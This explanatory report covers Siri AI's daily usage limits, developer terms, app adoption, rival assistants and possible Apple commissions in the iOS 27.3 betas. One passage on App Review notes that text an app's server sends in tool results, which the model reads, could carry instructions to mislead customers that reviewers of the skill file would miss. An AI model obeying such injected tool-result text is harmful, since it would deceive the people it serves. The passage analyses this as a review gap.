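The second public betas followed on 19 November. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Releases Third Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* that public testers got the same versions as developers in the third round. Anyone can sign up for a public beta, but to use other companies' integrations, they would still need a test version of each app from its developer.

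In the second beta, Apple added a daily limit on how much people can use Siri AI. This may be that beta's most important change for developers, even though it doesn't involve their code.

### Daily limits and paid plans

Apple had confirmed in September that Siri AI would have daily limits and that people could pay for more, as iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) reported. In early November, Radar Digital wrote that the limits would vary with the complexity of requests and demand on Apple's servers.

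The second beta clarified the limits on AI features that run on Apple's servers. Each device gets a free daily allowance, and a plan for iCloud+, Apple's online storage subscription, multiplies it by 2 to 20, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026). Apple hadn't given a number for the free allowance, which AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) describes as "quite vague."

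On 27 November, *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) reported a possible figure for the limit. Someone called Pdfu had found a base allowance of 20 tokens per device in the second beta. "Token" must mean a unit of usage here, because 20 language-model tokens would be about one sentence of text. Five days later, *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) described the change as a reported drop from 320 requests a day to 20.

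If both figures are right and count the same thing, the plans would work out like this:

| Allowance | Requests per day | Compared with 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 20 | 94 percent less |
| 2 times the free amount | 40 | 88 percent less |
| 16 times | 320 | The same |
| 20 times | 400 | 25 percent more |

A subscriber would then need 16 times the free allowance to keep what everyone reportedly has now. But the number 20 comes from beta software, and Apple could change it before the release. A token also may not equal a request. If complicated requests use more tokens, as Apple's statements about complexity suggest, some people would get fewer than 20 free requests a day. Requests that the phone handles by itself shouldn't count toward the allowance.

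Tool intents are likely to use up the allowance faster than many of Siri's older abilities, because they always go through Apple's servers in the preview. Skills could use it up even faster. If each of the 32 tool calls allowed within a skill used one token, a single long task could exceed the free daily allowance. Apple may well deduct fewer tokens for a long task, but developers can't plan around a rate they don't know.

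David Pogue's log of a busy day with Siri AI has 14 requests, mostly questions and searches. That is under the limit of 20, but someone who also used Siri AI to order food, record players' attendance and change bookings could easily reach it.

*Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay* (Velasco, 2026) describes the plans as an attempt to cash in on Siri AI. Running large models on servers is also expensive, and a free, unlimited service would cost Apple more as more apps joined.

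### Whether the developer or the user has to pay

At the question session on 5 November, Apple's engineers couldn't say whether usage limits applied to the developer or the user, and asked developers to post the question on Apple's forum. Much of the answer came with the second beta, released 11 days later. The allowance belongs to the device, and the user's iCloud+ plan raises it, so ordinary use seems to count toward the user's limit.

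This helps small developers, because the developer of Elite Hoops apparently wouldn't receive a bill for every player that coaches added by voice, even if the app became popular. But the developer can't control how much of the allowance is left. A coach who spent the morning asking Siri AI about flights and restaurants might find in the afternoon that it can't add Maya, and might blame Elite Hoops.

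It's also unclear what happens to a tool intent once the allowance runs out. Since tool intents don't work offline, the phone's own models probably can't take over, and the coach may have to wait until the next day or add Maya by hand. Developers can make running out less likely by using batch actions, which need fewer calls. They should also keep every feature available in the app itself.

It is less clear whether tests in Siri Evaluations count toward the same allowance. Catching an occasional mistake can take 59 runs of one scenario. If each run used one token from a free daily allowance of 20, those runs would take three days, and an app with 40 tools needs many scenarios. Apple could easily solve this by giving developers a separate allowance for testing, but it should announce it well before spring.

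### Terms and App Review

Apple has promised more details about the terms and policies for apps that use Siri AI, according to Radar Digital. Until then, developers have little guidance. In May 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum for any agreement that covered Siri and App Intents. The developer's app shows people their work schedules and submits time-off requests, and the company's lawyers wanted to see the terms. In the thread, *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, the developer reports finding only Section J of the Apple Developer Program License Agreement, the contract for developers who distribute apps through Apple.

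That was six months before tool intents existed. A lawyer might now also ask who is responsible if Siri AI requests the wrong day off, or orders a large bag of dog food when the customer wanted a small one. The shop, Apple and the customer could each reasonably argue that the mistake wasn't theirs.

Some rules in App Review, Apple's check of apps before they enter the App Store, could be a starting point. Under its guidelines for SiriKit and Shortcuts, developers should offer only actions that people would expect from the app, fulfill requests in the most direct way without inserting advertising, and ask for clarification only when necessary.

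If Apple applies the same rules to skills, a pet shop's skill could tell Siri AI to ask which size of bag the person wants, but could not tell it to recommend the most expensive food first. A harder case is a skill that tells Siri AI to mention a cheaper subscription whenever someone reorders the same food. Some customers would find that useful and others would consider it an advertisement.

Skills are also harder to review than screens. A reviewer can open a screen and see what it does, but the effect of a skill depends on the model and on what the person asks. A reviewer who reads the skill file would notice an obvious instruction to mislead customers, but not text that the app's server later sends in a tool's result, which the model also reads. Apple will probably need to read the skills, test how apps behave with Siri AI, and investigate complaints after release.

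Apple also still needs to make clear whether a tool intent can start an in-app purchase, and how the person would approve it. Under Apple's current rules, apps generally charge for physical goods and real-world services with a card or Apple Pay, but have to use Apple's in-app purchase system for most digital content, with exceptions that vary by country. Apple's examples for the preview, such as booking a reservation, fit most easily into the first group. If a coach asked Siri AI to buy an extra set of plays in Elite Hoops, that purchase would fall into the second.

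### What developers can do before spring

Developers can already do most of the technical work. They can write clear descriptions, combine steps that must happen in order, and use App Intents Testing to check that each action works. None of this depends on the missing rules, and much of it also makes their apps work better in Shortcuts.

Developers can also release some improvements now, because App Store apps can already use Apple's schemas, App Shortcuts and Spotlight indexing. If a developer adds team names to Spotlight this winter, coaches can search for them immediately, and the developer has one less thing to build in spring.

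Most apps will need ordinary updates and bug fixes before Apple accepts tool intents. Developers can avoid delaying these releases by keeping the new code easy to leave out. Otherwise, an urgent fix in February could be delayed by a feature that Apple won't accept until March or later.

It makes sense to hold off on anything that depends heavily on the limits or on App Review. For example, a developer shouldn't sell a subscription whose main benefit is ordering by voice 30 times a day, or promise customers a particular launch date. The developer of Elite Hoops could safely build tools for finding teams and adding players now, but should wait to sell extra plays until Apple publishes its rules for purchases.

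## Will people use their apps through Siri AI?

The November preview makes it possible for Siri AI to operate almost any app, but people may still prefer to open the app themselves. Some commentators expect a bigger change, in which Siri AI becomes the main layer between people and their apps. Someone would then ask for dog food instead of opening a pet shop's app, and might never see the shop's screens. That conclusion depends on five claims:

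1. Apps hold most of the actions people want from an assistant, and developers have already described many of them through App Intents.
2. Developers will open those actions to Siri AI.
3. Siri AI will be dependable enough for people to rely on.
4. People will prefer it to other assistants.
5. Businesses will be able to accept Apple's terms.

A more modest prediction is that people will use Siri AI for short tasks, such as repeating an order or adding a player to a team, and still open their apps to browse, compare and read. The evidence supports this prediction much better, and it requires fewer companies to take part.

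### What apps offer an assistant

Apple has a head start because developers have been describing their apps' actions since 2022. A year before the preview, Tkachenko wrote that App Intents "already resembles the foundation of modern AI agents." The number of actions should also grow as developers replace SiriKit, the older framework for Siri. Apple is retiring SiriKit, and developers have two to three years to move to App Intents, according to Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026). Companies that don't move will lose their SiriKit-based Siri support.

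The developer Manton Reece (2026) thinks relying on apps is the wrong long-term strategy for an assistant, because apps "can't work well across platforms." For example, Siri AI's access to an iPhone app doesn't carry over to a Windows PC, while an assistant that connects directly to a company's servers can work on both devices. Reece expects Apple's approach to work for now, though, and thinks some people will prefer it for privacy.

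Another problem is that people open many apps to look at something, not to get something done. Siri AI might find a video on YouTube, but the person still has to watch it. Shopping can involve either. Reordering dog food takes one sentence, but people usually want to look at many sofas before choosing one.

### Which companies have taken part

Independent developers mostly welcomed the preview, but large companies have been more hesitant. The best account of their position is The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple's new Siri AI* (2026), a New York Times article from early September. Before the launch, according to 9to5Mac, Mark Gurman reported that Apple was working with the companies behind eight popular apps to prepare those apps for the new Siri.

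| Company | On Gurman's list | What reporters found later |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's shopping app | Siri AI could open the app and search for paper towels but not order them |
| Google | YouTube | Gmail didn't support Siri AI, and Google declined to comment |
| Meta | Facebook, Threads, WhatsApp | Siri AI couldn't find WhatsApp messages, and Meta declined to comment |
| Uber | Uber | Ride requests built for the old Siri still worked |
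| Lyft | Not listed | Ride requests built for the old Siri still worked |
| AllTrails, Temu | Their main apps | No report |

All of these reports predate tool intents, so they are weak evidence of what the companies will do now. Amazon's case is especially ambiguous because it may not have been refusing anything. In September, none of Apple's domains covered shopping, and the in-app search domain only let Siri AI open an app at its search results, which is what the reporters saw.

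Gmail and WhatsApp are more informative examples because Apple already had domains for mail and messages. Google offers a similar way to find Gmail messages through its own assistant, Gemini. WhatsApp apparently let Siri AI send messages but not search them. Apple's September press release gave texting a friend in WhatsApp as an example of something that already worked. Meta may want to keep people's conversations away from a competing assistant, but it may also have privacy concerns. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, warned that AI assistants could accidentally expose private conversations.

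David Barnard of RevenueCat, which helps companies manage app subscriptions, told the Times to expect "a spectrum" of support for Siri AI. Some developers might use it only to open their apps, while others would integrate it much more deeply.

### Why a shop or a bank might refuse

When a customer searches a shop's app for dog food, the shop can show products whose makers have paid for a good position, suggest treats and offer a subscription. It also learns what the customer looked at but didn't buy. If the customer orders through Siri AI instead, the shop may receive only a request for one bag of food.

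That is a good trade only if enough of the orders are new. Suppose the shop makes $3 on a $60 order, plus $1 from advertising shown to the customer. If a regular customer switches to ordering through Siri AI, the shop loses the $1. If Siri AI brings in an order that would have gone to a competitor, the shop gains $3. The shop makes more money overall if more than a quarter of its Siri AI orders are new. If advertising brought in $3 per order, more than half would have to be new.

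This helps explain why Amazon might be more reluctant than a small pet shop. Amazon sells a lot of advertising in its search results, and most of its customers would probably order from it anyway. It also has its own assistant, Alexa+, to promote.

Eric Seufert, who analyzes mobile advertising, told the Times that developers would ask "how much does integrating whittle away at my relationship with the consumer." Companies also want to control how their products appear. In June, a developer in the forum thread *App Intents* asked whether Siri AI would show an app's results in Siri's own window or send people to the app, and how much say developers would have. Developers will be able to customize Siri's snippets, but these have much less room than a shop's own page, and someone using AirPods won't see them.

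Other businesses have different reasons to hesitate or take part:

- A bank has less advertising to lose, but mistakes can be much more expensive. It might let Siri AI check a balance or freeze a lost card but keep transfers inside its app.
- A parcel company has little reason to refuse, since a customer who asks Siri AI where a package is doesn't need to call. A food delivery company is more like the shop, because restaurants often pay for a better position in its app.
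- A small developer may want to sell AI features. If Elite Hoops charged for an assistant that finds plays, coaches might not pay once Siri AI could find them too.

The fear that Siri AI will compare every shop and buy from the cheapest may be exaggerated. In the preview, Siri AI can use an app's custom tools only if something brings that app into the request, such as the person naming it. Customers who ask for dog food from a particular shop already have a relationship with that shop. But Apple could later change the rule about when Siri AI can use an app's tools, and a business that has invested in Siri AI might find it hard to leave.

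Competition gives companies another reason to support Siri AI. The podcast panel summarized by TWiT predicted that support would become a "baseline expectation" and that apps without it would lose relevance. That seems most likely where people can easily switch. If two pet shops sell the same food and only one takes spoken orders, the other may lose customers. But few people would leave WhatsApp just because Siri AI can't search it, since their friends are there.

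Smaller companies will therefore probably adopt tool intents first. This is good for people who use those companies' apps, but a serious problem for the idea of Siri AI as the main way to use apps, because people spend much of their time in apps from the companies that have the most to lose.

### Knowing what will work

Tests so far suggest that Siri AI can find things, but its ability to operate apps is less proven, and long tasks give it more chances to fail. Patchy app support makes this worse, because even an assistant that rarely makes mistakes can be frustrating if people can't predict which apps it works with. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told the Times that when people don't know what an assistant can do, "you end up not doing it."

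This could discourage developers too. If customers try Siri AI with three apps and two don't work, they may not try a fourth, even if its developer has done everything right. That developer would then see few requests and have little reason to improve the tools.

People can use Siri AI without knowing everything it can do. A coach who adds players every week only has to learn that Siri AI can add them in Elite Hoops. In the 27.3 betas, Siri AI can list the tasks it can do in Apple's own apps. If Apple extended this to every installed app, people would have less to guess. They could then come to trust Siri AI with a few regular tasks long before they trusted it with everything on their phones.

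### What rival assistants can reach

Siri AI's main rivals reach apps and services in different ways:

| Assistant | How it works | What it can reach that Siri AI can't | What Siri AI can reach that it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Android | Calls functions that apps declare, and can tap through the screens of some apps | Android apps, including some whose developers have declared nothing | Apple's Messages and the declared actions of iPhone apps |
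| Apps inside ChatGPT | Connects to a company's servers | The same service on an Android phone, a Windows PC or the web | Apple's Messages, the screen of another iPhone app, and apps that keep their data only on the device |
| Agents that operate the screen | Look at the screen, then click and type | Websites and computer programs with no declared actions | Apps on an iPhone |

Gemini on Android is the closest equivalent. Google's AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16 in 2025, let developers describe an app's actions and their inputs so that an authorized assistant can call them on the phone. AppFunctions are much like tool intents and have the same weakness, which is that they depend on developers to describe those actions.

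Google has also tried a way around this. In February 2026, it announced a test in which Gemini could operate certain food delivery, grocery and ride apps by tapping through their screens, which Siri AI can't do. The test began with a few Samsung and Pixel phones in the United States and South Korea.

OpenAI instead lets people use apps inside ChatGPT to book travel, create playlists and edit designs, as Perez (2025) described in *It’s not too late for Apple to get AI right*. These apps build on MCP, so they run on the company's servers and a single integration can serve people on many kinds of device. Reece's objection favors this sort of assistant. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by spring 2026, according to eWeek's *iOS 27 Siri App*.

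But ChatGPT can't search Apple's Messages for the restaurant a friend recommended, and it can't call the tools in Elite Hoops. Tkachenko complained in 2025 that only Apple's software could discover and use App Intents, which kept other companies from building assistants on them. That restriction is one of Siri AI's biggest advantages and is at the center of Apple's dispute with the European Union.

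Apple may give rival chatbots a limited role in Siri. iClarified's *Apple to Open Siri to Third-Party AI Assistants* (2026) relays a March Bloomberg report that Apple planned to let chatbots such as Gemini and Claude answer requests through Siri. Under the reported plan, a person might get a better explanation of a basketball tactic from Claude but still need Siri AI to operate an app, for example to add a player to the team.

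### Agents that click for themselves

Some agents can use an app without help from its developer. They take a screenshot, decide where to click or what to type, do it, and take another screenshot to see what happened. To add Maya to the Tigers on a website, such an agent would open the team's page, press a button, fill in four boxes and save. That is at least seven actions, each of which could go wrong. With a tool intent, Siri AI can make the same change in one call after it has found the team.

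The tool intent should be faster and more reliable, but an agent that clicks through web pages can use almost any website, including the many that will never support Siri AI. Claude and Codex can already work this way on a Mac. On an iPhone, Apple keeps apps separate from one another, so another company's agent can't tap through someone's banking app.

A company can also object to an agent that uses its website without its cooperation or permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. A business that wants to keep its direct contact with customers has even more reason to resist an agent it never agreed to.

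Apple seems to be interested in this approach too. *Apple Will Charge Rent to Every Agent* (Feeley, 2026) quotes an Apple job posting from 17 November for work on an agent that can "use a computer the way a capable person does." According to the posting, the agent would browse the web, work across apps and run commands. The posting doesn't mean Apple will release such an agent, and Bloomberg described Apple's agent as being at an early stage. But if Apple releases one that can operate screens, refusing to offer tool intents will protect a company much less than it does now.

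### Is Apple building up or catching up?

*Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* (Viticci, 2026), a column from July, defends Apple's strategy, arguing that the company starts with a product that ordinary people can use and improves it until it also suits experts. Viticci spent the first couple of weeks with Siri AI trying to use it in place of Codex and decided that this was a mistake. The first version of Siri AI wasn't meant to spend hours on a difficult project.

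To Viticci, Apple's models felt about two years behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Siri AI wasn't a good fit for Viticci's work, partly because it couldn't use third-party apps. Viticci still expected it to be a "massive success," since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls an operating system. For most people's routine tasks, a moderately good model with access to the whole phone may be more useful than a much better one without it. Four months later, the preview began to address the lack of third-party app support.

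Stratechery's *The iPhone's Last Stand* similarly describes the "massive advantage" of a platform people already trust, and argues that Siri's access to personal information sets it apart. But it adds that Siri's reach into other apps depends on how much those apps offer.

Others think Apple is trying to catch up. Caswell wondered in June whether Siri AI was too little, too late. The TWiT panel also thought Apple was behind, but liked its emphasis on privacy and consent. Feeley points out that Apple spent $45.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026 and still needed Google's technology for its main AI product, and quotes The Verge's summary of a Bloomberg report that Apple "has no illusions that it's keeping pace with its rivals."

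Both views can be right. Apple is behind on models and ahead on access to the iPhone, and which matters more depends on the task. Texting Sam that you're running late requires very little intelligence but needs access to Messages. Planning a two-week trip on a tight budget requires a lot of reasoning, and much of the information is on the web. Siri AI is well placed to win the first kind of request, but much less so the second.

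Habit could still change this division. Someone who already asks ChatGPT about everything may start there even for errands, especially if the shop or travel company is available in ChatGPT. Siri AI has the advantage of not needing to be installed on an iPhone, but Siri has been on iPhones since 2011, and many people learned to use it only for timers.

### What Apple might charge

Apple hasn't announced a fee for taking orders through Siri AI. In May, The Information reported that Apple had told some developers it wouldn't charge a commission in the early stages but hadn't ruled out charging one later. 9to5Mac's *Apple wants apps to integrate with Siri in iOS 27* quotes the report, which names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the Chinese companies Apple was courting. Some developers in China were holding back because they feared fees. A MacRumors passage quoted in Numeric Citizen's *Who Wants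 To Pay Fees In a Commodity Market?* (2026) says the three companies don't want to end up paying Apple.

If the pet shop makes $3 on a $60 order, a 5 percent commission would take the whole profit. Apple's current rules generally let apps sell physical goods without paying Apple a commission, so a charge on dog food would be a big change. Apple already takes a share of many digital sales, so a fee on those would be less surprising. 9to5Mac found it hard to see how a fee would work if the integrations were just App Intents.

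Feeley expects Apple to charge other companies' agents for access to its devices, and cites the history of its App Store fees. In March 2008, Steve Jobs said Apple wasn't planning to profit from the App Store, but when the store opened that July, Apple took a 30 percent commission. When a US court later ordered Apple to let developers link to cheaper purchases elsewhere, Apple charged 27 percent on those purchases. A judge held the company in contempt in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that finding in December. The Supreme Court will hear part of Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027.

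This history gives businesses good reason not to treat an early free period as a promise. But it doesn't show that Apple will charge for Siri AI, and the court rulings may make Apple more careful. Apple also needs apps to take part for Siri AI to be useful, which gives popular apps some bargaining power. In August, *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access* (Mendes, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Apple was pursuing content deals worth up to nine figures to improve Siri AI's access to news. If Apple will pay for news, it may at least be willing to let large shops take part for free.

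A shop can withdraw its tools if the terms get worse, but by then some of its customers may be used to ordering by voice and might switch to a competitor that accepts the fee. Refusing is safest before customers depend on the feature, which helps explain why companies are worrying about a commission that doesn't exist yet.

On 6 December, Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]*, reported that Apple had also discussed an App Store for AI agents, in which downloading an iPhone app could automatically install a companion agent. If a shop's agent could talk to customers directly, suggesting treats or explaining why one food costs more than another, the shop might regain some of the contact it loses when Siri AI handles the whole order. An App Store for agents would also give Apple an obvious place to collect a commission.
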